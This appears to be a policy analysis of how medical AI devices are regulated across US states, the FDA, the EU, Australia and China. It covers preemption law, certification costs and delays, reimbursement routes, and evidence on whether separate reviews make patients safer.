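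Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA permission. The app appears to be one under the criteria for decision support software, because it analyzes images to choose a treatment and gives the result to a patient instead of a health professional. The Utah office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that does not settle Gerke's question.

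Every prescription in the pilot is issued under a physician's name and license, and patients keep their right to sue for malpractice. Using a physician's license also helps the pilot comply with another federal rule that requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner licensed by law.

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created similar programs, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would allow waivers of federal rules as well, for up to ten years.

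### When device law overrides state law

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 limit what states may require of medical devices. Under 21 U.S.C. 360k, a state may not impose a requirement on a device if the requirement is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device and concerns safety, effectiveness or another matter that the federal requirement covers.

This provision can preempt lawsuits as well as statutes, because a jury that awards damages for an unsafe design in effect requires the maker to use a different one. Two Supreme Court cases, both against the device maker Medtronic, established how far this protects companies.

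In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a Florida woman sued after a wire in her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The Supreme Court allowed her claims. The wire had only 510(k) clearance, which meant the FDA had found it equivalent to one already on the market but had not required a particular design. Nobody had formally reviewed the safety of the earlier wire. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review.

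*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its safety and effectiveness directly, and Medtronic needed permission for design changes that affected safety. The Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred the patient's claims. Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device, but only for violating the federal requirements.

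Like the pacemaker wire in Lohr, nearly all AI devices have 510(k) clearance rather than premarket approval. If a triage program misses a collapsed lung, the patient can generally sue the maker under state law for a defective design, and the clearance does not automatically defeat the claim. State courts therefore examine some safety questions that the FDA considered only by comparing the device with a predicate.

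Courts have sometimes found that the FDA's special controls for a type of class II device displace conflicting state duties, even without premarket approval. A maker that used the exact warning the FDA required has a better defense against a claim that it should have used a different one.

Easier review therefore leaves makers with less legal protection. When the FDA moved detection software for mammograms from class III to class II in 2020, new products no longer needed a premarket approval application, but they also lost the broad protection of *Riegel*.

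Section 360k is unlikely to preempt most of the state laws in the table, because they regulate hospitals, clinicians and insurers. Under an FDA regulation, it also does not preempt state requirements for licensing medical practice. Illinois could face a harder case if the FDA authorized a therapy chatbot for use without a therapist. The company would argue that the state had banned its device, and Illinois would reply that it had only decided who may practice therapy. Section 360k does not apply to software that is not legally a device, such as a chatbot sold for general wellness.

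### Attempts at a national override

Broader preemption would need a new federal law, which Congress has not passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers revived the idea in November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

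Two drafts followed in 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December, so the state laws on AI in care still apply.

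The effect of federal pre-emption on health care would depend on the law's wording. The House draft covers state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). California's limits on insurers and Illinois's limits on therapy concern the use of AI, so they would probably remain in force under such a law. A ban on all state AI rules could void them, and the FDA could not replace them because it does not regulate insurers or license therapists.

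### One CE mark, many payers

European law protects device makers from extra national approvals more fully than section 360k does. Article 24 of the MDR forbids member states to block or restrict the sale of devices that comply with the regulation, whatever their risk class. France once required its own certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice explained that medical software with a CE mark may circulate throughout the EU without such extra certification.

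A country that must allow a device's sale does not have to pay for the device. Few patients will buy a therapy app for several hundred euros if public insurance covers other treatments, so national payment rules can determine whether a company enters a market.

Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 created a way for statutory health insurance to cover health apps. The federal device agency, BfArM, has three months to decide whether to list an app. Once an app is listed, statutory insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, must pay for it when a doctor prescribes it. The app needs a CE mark, and its maker must also meet German requirements for data protection, security and data exchange. Germany imposes these national requirements as conditions of payment. They would be hard to justify under Article 24 if an app had to meet them before it could be sold.

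The maker must also show that the app benefits patients or improves their care. If it does not yet have enough evidence, it can get a provisional listing for a year, sometimes two, while it runs a study, and insurers pay in the meantime. Makers of class IIb apps, which became eligible in 2024, must prove a medical benefit from the start. The route covers only apps that patients use, so a hospital's chest X-ray program does not qualify.

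German statutory insurers had spent about €234 million on these apps by the end of 2024, according to their national association. The association objects to paying for apps before their makers have proved a benefit, and to letting makers set their own prices, within certain ceilings, for the first year. After that, the association and the makers negotiate the price.

In 2023, France introduced a comparable route called PECAN, with tighter limits on spending. Early payment lasts one year and the maker cannot renew it. The national health authority first assesses whether the product is likely to offer a benefit, and another agency checks the product's security and ability to exchange data. For a therapy app, the government pays a fixed €435 for the first three months and €38.30 a month after that, up to about €780 a year.

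If a company charges €500 per quarter for an app in its first year in Germany, a patient who uses it all year would bring in €2,000 there and about €780 in France. The company needs only one CE mark, but it must complete two national applications, pass two sets of technical checks and persuade two groups of assessors that the app is worth the money.

### Local experiment or one rule

Utah's argument for experimenting is that lawmakers know too little about AI prescribing to write a permanent rule. A pilot with 100 patients and a fixed end date is easier to reverse than a national law, and other states can choose whether to copy it. Europe's experience offers some support for this argument. Germany tried paying for apps before their makers had finished studying them, and France later adopted the idea with a shorter period and fixed prices.

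Others can learn from Utah's experiment only if its results are reliable and public. Utah publishes its agreements with the companies, requires monthly reports and checks the key figures, so it learns more than most states would from ordinary medical practice. But the companies supply much of the data, and agreement rates don't measure how patients would have fared without the AI. Comparing these patients with similar ones who got their prescriptions in the usual way would be more informative than recording more approvals.

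The case for a single national rule is strongest for the product itself. Moving a chest X-ray program from Nevada to California does not make it less accurate, so 50 separate state reviews of its accuracy would mostly repeat the same work. The state laws described here do not require such reviews. A national hospital group can comply with many of them through one policy of telling every patient about AI and having a clinician review its output. This may mean disclosing more than some states require, but the group does not need a different device.

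No single policy can satisfy both California and Utah on AI that acts alone. If Nolla Health's app proves safe, a clinic in Los Angeles still could not let it prescribe independently, and patients there would have to wait for an appointment that patients in Salt Lake City no longer need. If the app misses skin cancers that a doctor would have noticed, California's rule will have protected its residents from that harm. A national rule adopted today would have to choose between the two states' approaches before Utah has even one year of results.

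## How much separate approvals cost and how long they delay devices

A company that wants to sell the same chest X-ray software in the United States, Europe, China and Australia needs four approvals. It pays for reviews and audits, produces evidence in the form each regulator requires, and employs people to write and maintain the files. It also loses revenue in each market while it waits. The fees are the easiest of these costs to look up, and in Europe they are probably among the smallest.

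### Fees and audits

The FDA publishes its fees and adjusts them every October. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a 510(k) cost $26,067, a De Novo request $173,782 and a premarket approval application $579,272. Companies with annual sales of up to $100 million could pay a quarter of these amounts, or $6,517 for a 510(k). Each establishment that makes devices also owed an annual registration fee of $11,423. Small companies got no general discount on this fee, so they could pay more for registration than for clearance.

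Notified bodies all set and publish their own fees, but most don't use the EU's standard template, so offers are hard to compare. The most detailed European figures are in the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025), a review of how the MDR and IVDR worked up to the end of 2024. The Commission asked manufacturers what their certificates had cost in total, including staff, documents and clinical data, and asked notified bodies what they had charged. The table gives the averages for the latest MDR certificates.

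| Certificate | Notified body's fees | Manufacturer's total cost | Total upkeep per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system (how the company designs and makes its devices) | €48,968 | €882,988 (56 respondents) | €73,244 |
| Product (one device's technical file) | €68,309 | €385,617 (33 respondents) | €48,503 |

Class IIb software such as Annalise Enterprise normally needs only the quality system certificate. Fees make up about 6% of the total cost of that certificate and 18% of the total cost of a product certificate. These shares are rough because the figures come from two different groups, but even if fees were twice as high, they would be well under half the total. Halving the fee for a quality system certificate would save a manufacturer about €24,000 of the €883,000 total cost.

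The totals are unreliable. Manufacturers reported an average of €641,878 for their first quality system certificate, 27% less than for their latest, and €616,981 for their first product certificate, far more than for their latest. The two costs may have moved in opposite directions, but fewer companies answered the questions about first certificates, and a few unusual answers can greatly change the average of a small sample. Under the IVDR, five manufacturers reported an average of €1.2 million for a first quality system certificate. One paid €5.5 million for a certificate covering several devices, and without that manufacturer the average falls to €131,823.

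The Commission advises readers to treat its survey figures as indicative ranges. It had no reliable cost data from before 2017 to compare them with, and the averages combine software with implants and surgical instruments. The figures show the rough scale of an AI tool's approval costs, but they are not a reliable basis for a company's budget.

### Evidence that a second regulator wants again

Manufacturers told the Commission that the average cost of a clinical evaluation ranged from about €27,700 for reusable surgical instruments to €250,000 for class III devices. The Commission obtained no figures for new clinical investigations, which tend to cost more.

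These are the costs of one approval, and a company that sold only in Europe would have to pay them too. Separate approvals add only the cost of work the company would not have done for its first market, so adding up the full cost of every approval exaggerates the cost of fragmentation. As a hypothetical example, suppose each approval would cost €1 million on its own, and the company can reuse 60% of the work from the first for each of the others. Two extra approvals then add €0.8 million, for a total of €1.8 million. If the company could reuse nothing, they would add €2 million.

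How much of one application a company can reuse in another depends on what each regulator requires. NeurocareAI could submit the test on stored X-rays that it ran for the FDA as part of a European clinical evaluation, but for China it would usually need a clinical trial, which would probably be the most expensive part of the application.

Some repetition happens inside the EU. A company that runs a clinical study in several member states faces different procedures, deadlines and fees, according to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a paper that accompanied the proposed reform of device law. The Commission also says that, because the MDR limits the use of data from equivalent devices, some studies repeat what earlier ones had already established.

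### Staff and documentation

After certification, a European manufacturer writes separate plans for monitoring the device and for collecting further clinical data, a report on those data, and a periodic safety report. The European Commission found that these documents often contain the same information. Authorities and notified bodies may also both assess the same serious incident.

Duplicate registration annoys companies but probably costs them far less than keeping up a quality system certificate, which averages €73,244 a year. While the EU's device database, EUDAMED, was incomplete, some manufacturers also had to register in national databases. Manufacturers at a Commission workshop estimated that this took one employee several days a year, though small companies may also have to adapt their software and translate data.

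A device maker also needs people who know each market's rules. The available average costs do not separate these people's salaries from the other costs of preparing the file, so it is unclear how much of the total a shared format would save.

### How long certification takes

The FDA's 90-day target for a 510(k) excludes the time a company spends answering the agency's questions. The agency and industry have also agreed on a goal of 112 days on average, including this time, for applications filed in fiscal years 2025 to 2027. For De Novo requests, the FDA aims to decide 70% within 150 days, again excluding the company's time.

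European certification takes much longer. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the Commission, regularly surveys notified bodies. All 53 bodies took part in the 20th survey, with data up to February 28, 2026. They reported how long they usually took to issue a new MDR certificate after signing a contract with the manufacturer.

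| Time from contract to certificate | Quality system only (47 bodies) | Quality system and product (39 bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of notified bodies, not of certificates. A body that issues ten certificates a year counts as much as one that issues a thousand, so the table does not show how long the average manufacturer waits.

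Counting from the signing of the contract also leaves out the time before it. The manufacturer and the notified body signed within two months of the application in about two-thirds of cases, but took more than six months in about one in 18. Before applying, manufacturers generally spent 6 to 12 months preparing the file, according to an official survey reported in *EU Commission Publishes Second Survey Results Medical Device Availability* (Cernescu and Loh, 2025). A company that needs only a quality system certificate should therefore expect the process to take one to two and a half years from the start of preparation.

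These years are not directly comparable with the FDA's 112 days, which leave out preparation. The FDA also does not normally audit a company's quality system before granting a 510(k), whereas the notified body does so before issuing the company's first certificate. A company that already has a European certificate can avoid some of this work for its next product. Even so, a first certificate usually takes more than a year after the contract, which is long for software that its maker may want to retrain every few months.

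### Who causes the wait

In the first years of the MDR, there were too few notified bodies. Becoming one took an average of 1,041 days, according to the European Commission, although the most recent applicant needed 745. Manufacturers now rarely describe capacity as the main problem for medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's 19th survey found that 48 of the 52 bodies that certify under the MDR accept new clients.

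RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that notified bodies have reduced their staff because they had less work. The number of certificates grew by 45% in 2025, after roughly doubling in each of the two previous years.

Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' own association, reports 25,978 MDR applications and 13,953 certificates at 41 of the 52 bodies by the end of 2025. The difference between these totals is not the number of applications still waiting. In the official surveys, applications include requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates.

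Certification has stayed slow even though capacity has improved. Certifying a quality system and product together took 13 to 24 months in most cases in late 2024, according to the Commission, and 82% of notified bodies still reported times in that range in February 2026. Notified bodies attribute this to incomplete and late files from manufacturers. Only 14 of the 52 told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In the previous survey, 48 said manufacturers asked to submit technical files later than agreed, and 20 of these said it happened with more than half of the files.

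Notified bodies and manufacturers each have an interest in blaming the other for delays. Manufacturers complain that notified bodies interpret the same requirement differently, which makes it harder to know what a complete file must contain. The European Commission found that the two sides account for almost equal shares of the certification time. If so, a notified body that worked twice as fast would shorten an 18-month certification by only four or five months.

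### Small companies

About 90% of notified bodies' MDR clients are small or medium-sized companies, with up to 250 employees. A large manufacturer paid 165% more for its latest quality system certificate than a smaller one, but a company with a hundred times the sales can easily afford the difference. The European Commission concluded that small companies bear a disproportionate share of the costs. This is very likely true, but the Commission relied mainly on what companies wrote in its consultations, because its cost data did not allow a proper comparison by company size.

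Surveys of manufacturers rely on answers from an interested party, even when a public institute runs them. The Austrian National Public Health Institute analyzed 213 responses to its latest survey of manufacturers and their EU representatives, down from 658 in the first. It distributed the survey link through trade associations, authorities and social media, so it does not know how many companies saw the link or what share replied. Companies with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer.

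The trade association MedTech Europe has a more direct interest because it campaigns for lighter rules. In its 2024 survey, which the Commission cites, 52% of manufacturers intended to transfer their devices for rare conditions to the MDR and 29% planned to transfer none. Companies may change these plans when the deadline moves, which has happened more than once.

Official notifications suggest a smaller problem so far. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients. The Commission had received about 40 such warnings by the time of its evaluation, roughly a third of them for devices with no alternative. That count excludes devices whose loss would only be inconvenient and products that companies never launched in Europe. The Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate how much the regulations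 alone had reduced the supply of devices.

### What the EU reform might save

The Commission estimates that its proposed reform of device law would save about €3.3 billion a year. Europe has just over 38,000 device manufacturers, so the saving would average about €87,000 each if they received all of it. The true average would be lower, because about half of notified bodies' MDR clients are outside the EU and would benefit too.

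The calculation depends on how many devices, certificates and companies there are and how they divide between risk classes. The Commission's evaluation, published on the same day, lists all three totals among the gaps in its data. Some of the saving would also be a transfer. If a notified body charges a small company less for an audit that takes just as much work, the company gains what the notified body loses, and society saves nothing.

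The estimate is therefore useful for its order of magnitude, about 2% of the €170 billion-a-year European device market. It does not include any harm to patients if lighter checks let through a bad device. The Commission also did not calculate a cost-benefit ratio for the existing rules.

### When a market is not worth entering

Waiting costs a company the profit it would have made. A simple model combines this loss with the cost of approval:

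value of entering a market = yearly margin × (product life − delay) − approval cost

The margin is what the company earns in that market after production and sales costs. Product life runs from the date the company could have started selling if no approval were required to the date a newer product replaces this one.

In a hypothetical example, a program has a five-year life and an approval that costs €1 million. It earns €0.4 million a year in a small market and €4 million a year in a large one.

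| | Delay of 1.5 years | Delay of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Small market | 0.4 × 3.5 − 1 = €0.4 million | 0.4 × 2.5 − 1 = €0 |
| Large market | 4 × 3.5 − 1 = €13 million | 4 × 2.5 − 1 = €9 million |

The extra year costs the company ten times as much in the large market, but the company still enters. In the small market, the same year removes all the profit, so the company has no reason to apply. A product therefore tends to reach patients late in large markets and may never reach those in small ones.

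In the small market, lowering the approval cost by €0.4 million would help the company as much as approving the product a year sooner. If the company also had to spend the European average of €73,244 a year to maintain its certificate, its profit with the shorter delay would fall from €0.4 million to about €0.14 million.

The result depends heavily on whether a later launch also means a later end to sales. A rival's better algorithm may make the program obsolete on the same date whether approval takes one year or three, in which case each month of delay removes a month of sales. If the program instead sells for five years after launch, the company earns the same €2 million later and loses only what it could have done with the money in the meantime. AI software is probably closer to the first case, because models improve quickly.

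The model also treats each market separately. A company can use one European quality system certificate for several products, and evidence from one market can lower the cost of approval in the next.

### The same products in the United States and Australia

*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) compared the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices with the list that Australia's TGA first published in September 2025. On January 5, 2026, the FDA's list had 1,357 entries and the TGA's had 125. Two of the researchers independently matched products by manufacturer, name and intended use.

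Of the 125 Australian entries, 71 (57%) had a match on the FDA's list. Of these, 56 were listed first in the US and 15 first in Australia. Some of the 54 products without a match may be too low in risk to appear on the FDA's list, which excludes devices exempt from FDA review before sale, while the Australian list includes class I software that makers certify themselves.

One product can have several rows on the FDA's list, while one entry on the Australian list can cover several models. When the researchers merged repeat entries for the same product, the totals fell to 1,063 for the FDA and 123 for the TGA, so the American list was still more than eight times as long. The TGA also searches less text for AI-related terms than the FDA does, so its list probably misses more products.

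The researchers warn against using the listing dates to measure delays for patients. A listing permits sale, but it does not show when the company wanted to enter the market, when the product went on sale or when a clinician first used it. A hospital might buy a program two years after its listing, or never. The researchers found that 56 products appeared on the US list first, but they do not report how long the gaps between listings were.

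Reports also put the lag between American and Chinese approval at 8 to 14 months. Without a named set of products and the date each company applied in China, readers can't tell how much of that lag is due to the regulator's review and how much to the company's own timing. The official limits for the NMPA's technical review add up to about seven months if the company has to supply more material. The clinical trial comes before that review, so a company that starts it only after American clearance will be approved later in China however fast the NMPA works.

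### Whether fragmentation causes the delays

Regulation affects where companies launch first. Under the EU's older, looser rules, European patients could get some innovative devices several years before Americans, according to research the European Commission cites. Companies now increasingly launch in the US first and describe its procedures as faster, cheaper and more predictable. Europe remained the world's second-largest device market throughout, so market size alone does not explain the change. In another example, Samsung's blood-pressure feature reached American watches 12 weeks after the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products.

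Market size is a serious rival explanation for a country such as Australia. Rowe and colleagues found that Australian manufacturers had 25 entries on the FDA's list and only 12 on Australia's. Repeat entries inflate the American figure, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is consistent with companies putting most of their effort into the market with the most hospitals, even when their home regulator is nearer and more familiar.

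Arranging payment can delay a product even after every regulator has approved it. The CE mark allows a device to be sold in all EU countries from the same day, so separate device approvals cannot explain why a German patient might get a therapy app two years before a French one. Similarly, the European Commission authorizes many drugs for the whole EU at once, yet patients in some member states wait many months longer than Germans because their health systems take longer to agree on a price. A single worldwide approval for medical AI would not remove these differences between countries.

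Companies also delay some applications on purpose. The TGA accepts evidence of approval by the FDA or under EU law, so a company can save money by finishing its American application first and using the result in Australia. Suppose the FDA clears a program in January 2025 and the TGA lists it in January 2027. If the company applied to the TGA in October 2026, the Australian review accounts for only three months of the two-year gap. The company chose to wait the other 21 months, though it may have done so because applying without the American result would have cost too much.

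To measure how much of such a gap comes from separate approvals, researchers would need the dates of application, approval, first sale and first payment for the same product in each market. The comparison of the American and Australian lists has only listing dates, and the European surveys have durations without matched products. Both are consistent with separate approvals causing part of the delay, but neither is enough to estimate how much. The case against fragmentation is probably strongest for small markets where regulators require their own evidence, because even a moderate extra cost can keep a company from applying there at all.

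## Whether separate reviews make patients safer

Separate reviews could be worth their cost and delay if they kept harmful devices away from patients. Most of the evidence compares strict review with lenient review, for example a regulator that demands a clinical trial with one that accepts less. In duplicated review, by contrast, a second regulator assesses a device that another has already assessed, and may ask for new evidence or for the same evidence in another format. Even if strict review protects patients, four reviews may protect them no better than one strict review.

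### The case for a second look

Every regulator makes mistakes, and a second one can catch some of them. A reviewer in Beijing may notice a weakness in the training data that a reviewer in Washington overlooked. The second reviewer also has no earlier decision to defend. If a country relies on another regulator's review instead of doing its own, it accepts that regulator's mistakes.

Past approvals of heart devices offer some evidence that separate reviews make patients safer. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 devices that had recently received the CE mark. Only seven also had FDA approval, which came three to seven years after European authorization. The FDA's review may have protected Americans from some of the other 20 devices. But some companies may never have applied to the FDA, so the figures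 do not show how many devices the agency would have refused.

The value of a second review depends on how much it differs from the first. Suppose companies submit 1,000 devices, 50 of them with a serious fault, and the first regulator catches 40 of the 50. If the second regulator requires different tests and also catches four in five faulty devices, it stops eight of the remaining ten. If it reads the same report of a test on the same stored X-rays, it will probably miss much of what the first missed, and may stop only one or two. In both cases, patients wait longer for the 950 devices without serious faults.

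### Accuracy in other hospitals and on other machines

A second review can differ from the first if it uses local test data, because an AI model that works well in one place may do worse in another. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) describes a model that detects a lung cancer biomarker in images of tumor tissue. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.870 on 294 slides from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 0.808 on 76 slides from Munich and 0.772 on 95 slides from a Swedish hospital. Chance may explain part of the gap because the European samples were small, but a Swedish regulator would still have good reason to ask for more Swedish slides.

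Large differences can also appear within one country. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI would have called back 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older Hologic machine, but 10.9% with a newer Hologic model.

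The team then ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it flags a mammogram, using images from 2016. At the two services, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Resetting the threshold was sensible because the AI was still as good as before at ranking suspicious images above normal ones. Regulators who based a separate British approval on the older images could easily have missed the problem.

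Resetting the threshold does not always solve the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compared an AI working alone with the usual reading by two radiologists. On Siemens and GE machines, the AI would have found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 women, and the radiologists found 4.85. With images from Philips machines included, the AI would have found fewer cancers than the radiologists, 4.90 against 5.07 per 1,000, even though each manufacturer's machines had their own threshold. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but the AI performed considerably worse on the Philips images.

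Tuberculosis programs already adjust AI to local conditions. The World Health Organization conditionally recommends software that reads chest X-rays for signs of the disease, but advises programs to calibrate the threshold locally and keep monitoring it, according to *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026). *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (2025) reports that one such product, CAD4TB, performed worse in older people and in people who had had tuberculosis before. Its results in South Africa and Lesotho also varied with the X-ray equipment. The appropriate threshold differed between versions 6 and 7, so a clinic may have to recalibrate after an update.

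These studies are good evidence for local testing, but accuracy often depends more on the hospital or machine than on the country. A national regulator can ask a company for results from the machines and patients in the country's hospitals without re-examining the software's design and risk controls.

### Clinical evidence behind American authorizations

A second regulator is more likely to find problems if the first accepted weak evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public documents for all 903 devices on its AI list through August 2024.

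| Clinical performance study in the public documents | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 55.9% |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 24.1% |
| Documents do not say | 180 | 19.9% |

Only 12 devices had a randomized trial, which is 2.4% of the 505 devices with a reported study and 1.3% of all 903 devices. Another 193 studies used existing data, and 41 followed patients forward without randomizing them. The documents did not include the design of the remaining 259 studies. Fewer than a third of the studies reported results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

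A missing clinical study is not always a failing. A company can show with technical measurements that its software makes an MRI image sharper, and a public summary may leave out tests that the FDA saw. But for many of the devices, a hospital can't tell from the public summary whether they will work for its own patients.

Studies of whether patients fare better are rarer still. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials, three of which had a main endpoint such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. The title overstates the finding, because the researchers identified trials through links in FDA summaries and could have missed those that began after clearance or that independent researchers ran abroad.

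These gaps are a reason for the FDA to demand more evidence. A second regulator that receives the same file may refuse the device, but it can't fill the gaps. But China usually requires a clinical trial for higher-risk AI, which can produce evidence that the FDA never had.

### Recalls

In the US, a recall can mean either removing a product or correcting it, for example with a software fix. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, bringing the total to 182 recall events, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

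Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The analysis adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for whether the product included hardware.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices from the earlier review. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. They had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one.

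The link with clinical studies was much less certain once Ren and colleagues accounted for hardware and other factors. Devices whose documents did not mention a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices whose documents mentioned one, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Better studies before sale may well prevent recalls, but this analysis can't rule out that they make no difference.

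Recall rates are also a poor measure of how well a regulator works. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, estimated that 32.0% of devices with premarket approval had a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6% of 510(k) devices. This is probably because the FDA reserves premarket approval, its strictest review, for the riskiest products. Recall rates are also hard to compare between countries, because an authority that monitors devices closely will find more faults.

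One result from Ren and colleagues suggests that regulators can learn from each other. They searched safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, along with American reports of malfunctions and injuries. Of the 826 devices that appeared in neither source, 2.7% had a US recall. Of the 25 that appeared only in the European notices, seven (28%) did. The FDA could use such notices as a warning, although the analysis does not establish that they came before the American recalls, and a company that discovers a fault may alert both continents at once. The FDA needs access to European safety data to use the notices, but that access does not require a second approval before sale.

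### Europe under looser and stricter rules

The best-known comparison of the two systems dates from before the EU tightened its law. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covered 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved first or only in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the US. After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

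This is fairly good evidence that looser review let riskier devices through, though companies may also have chosen to launch their less proven products in Europe. American requirements may also have helped Europeans. One of the study's authors told TCTMD, a news site for heart specialists, that European doctors seemed to be waiting for the results of US trials before recommending new devices. But the study compared devices by where they were first approved and did not measure whether a second review prevented harm, even though 129 of the devices were approved in Europe and later in the United States.

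The result is weak evidence about CE marks issued today. The European Commission linked the scandals over PIP breast implants, some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes to insufficient clinical data, a lack of scientific expertise in reviews and weak oversight of notified bodies. The MDR addressed all three weaknesses. For certain high-risk devices, for example, an independent expert panel now gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

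Manufacturers doubt that all of the stricter rules have helped. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026) points out that reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%. The association concludes that more reporting has not made devices safer and that some of it is redundant.

The figures come from the Commission and compare 2022 with 2024 for all medical devices, not just AI. They do not support the association's first conclusion. If 500 hospitals report that the same model of monitor failed to sound an alarm, one software correction can deal with all the reports, so there is no reason to expect corrective actions to rise as fast as reports. Reports can rise because devices have become more dangerous or because hospitals and companies have become better at reporting. The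 Commission warns that it can't distinguish between these causes, partly because most devices on the market still date from the old rules.

The claim of redundancy has more support. About a quarter of the manufacturers in the Commission's consultation said that some of their incident reports turned out not to meet the reporting requirements. This is a reason to clarify what companies must report, but it isn't evidence for or against having a second regulator review a device before sale.

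### The harm of waiting for a tool that works

A regulator that delays a useful device also harms patients, but incident reports don't record this harm, such as cancers that an unavailable program would have found. A Swedish trial gives an idea of its size. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared screening with AI support to the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those it rated high-risk to two, and also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

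Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

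In a country that screens a million women a year, that difference would mean about 1,400 more cancers found at screening annually. Earlier detection would not help all of those women, since some tumors grow too slowly to cause harm. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings are a better sign of what screening missed. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 210 women per million. That difference was not statistically significant, and the trial has not shown whether fewer women die with AI screening.

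The software, Transpara, has both FDA authorization and a CE mark, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so separate approvals aren't keeping it from patients. The trial does show how demanding the best evidence before sale can delay access, because hospitals could not have bought the program until 2026 if regulators had insisted on the full results first. It also gives the FDA a reason to ask for American data. As Kelly and colleagues note, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the US, so a program that replaces the second reader in Sweden would have to be used differently there.

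*Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* (Gandjour, 2026) estimates how many deaths the stricter EU rules prevent and cause in Germany. In the main scenario, the rules prevent 225 to 1,875 deaths from faulty devices a year, while product withdrawals cause 163 to 1,884 deaths a year. Certification delays cause another 700 to 4,200 deaths in total during the transition.

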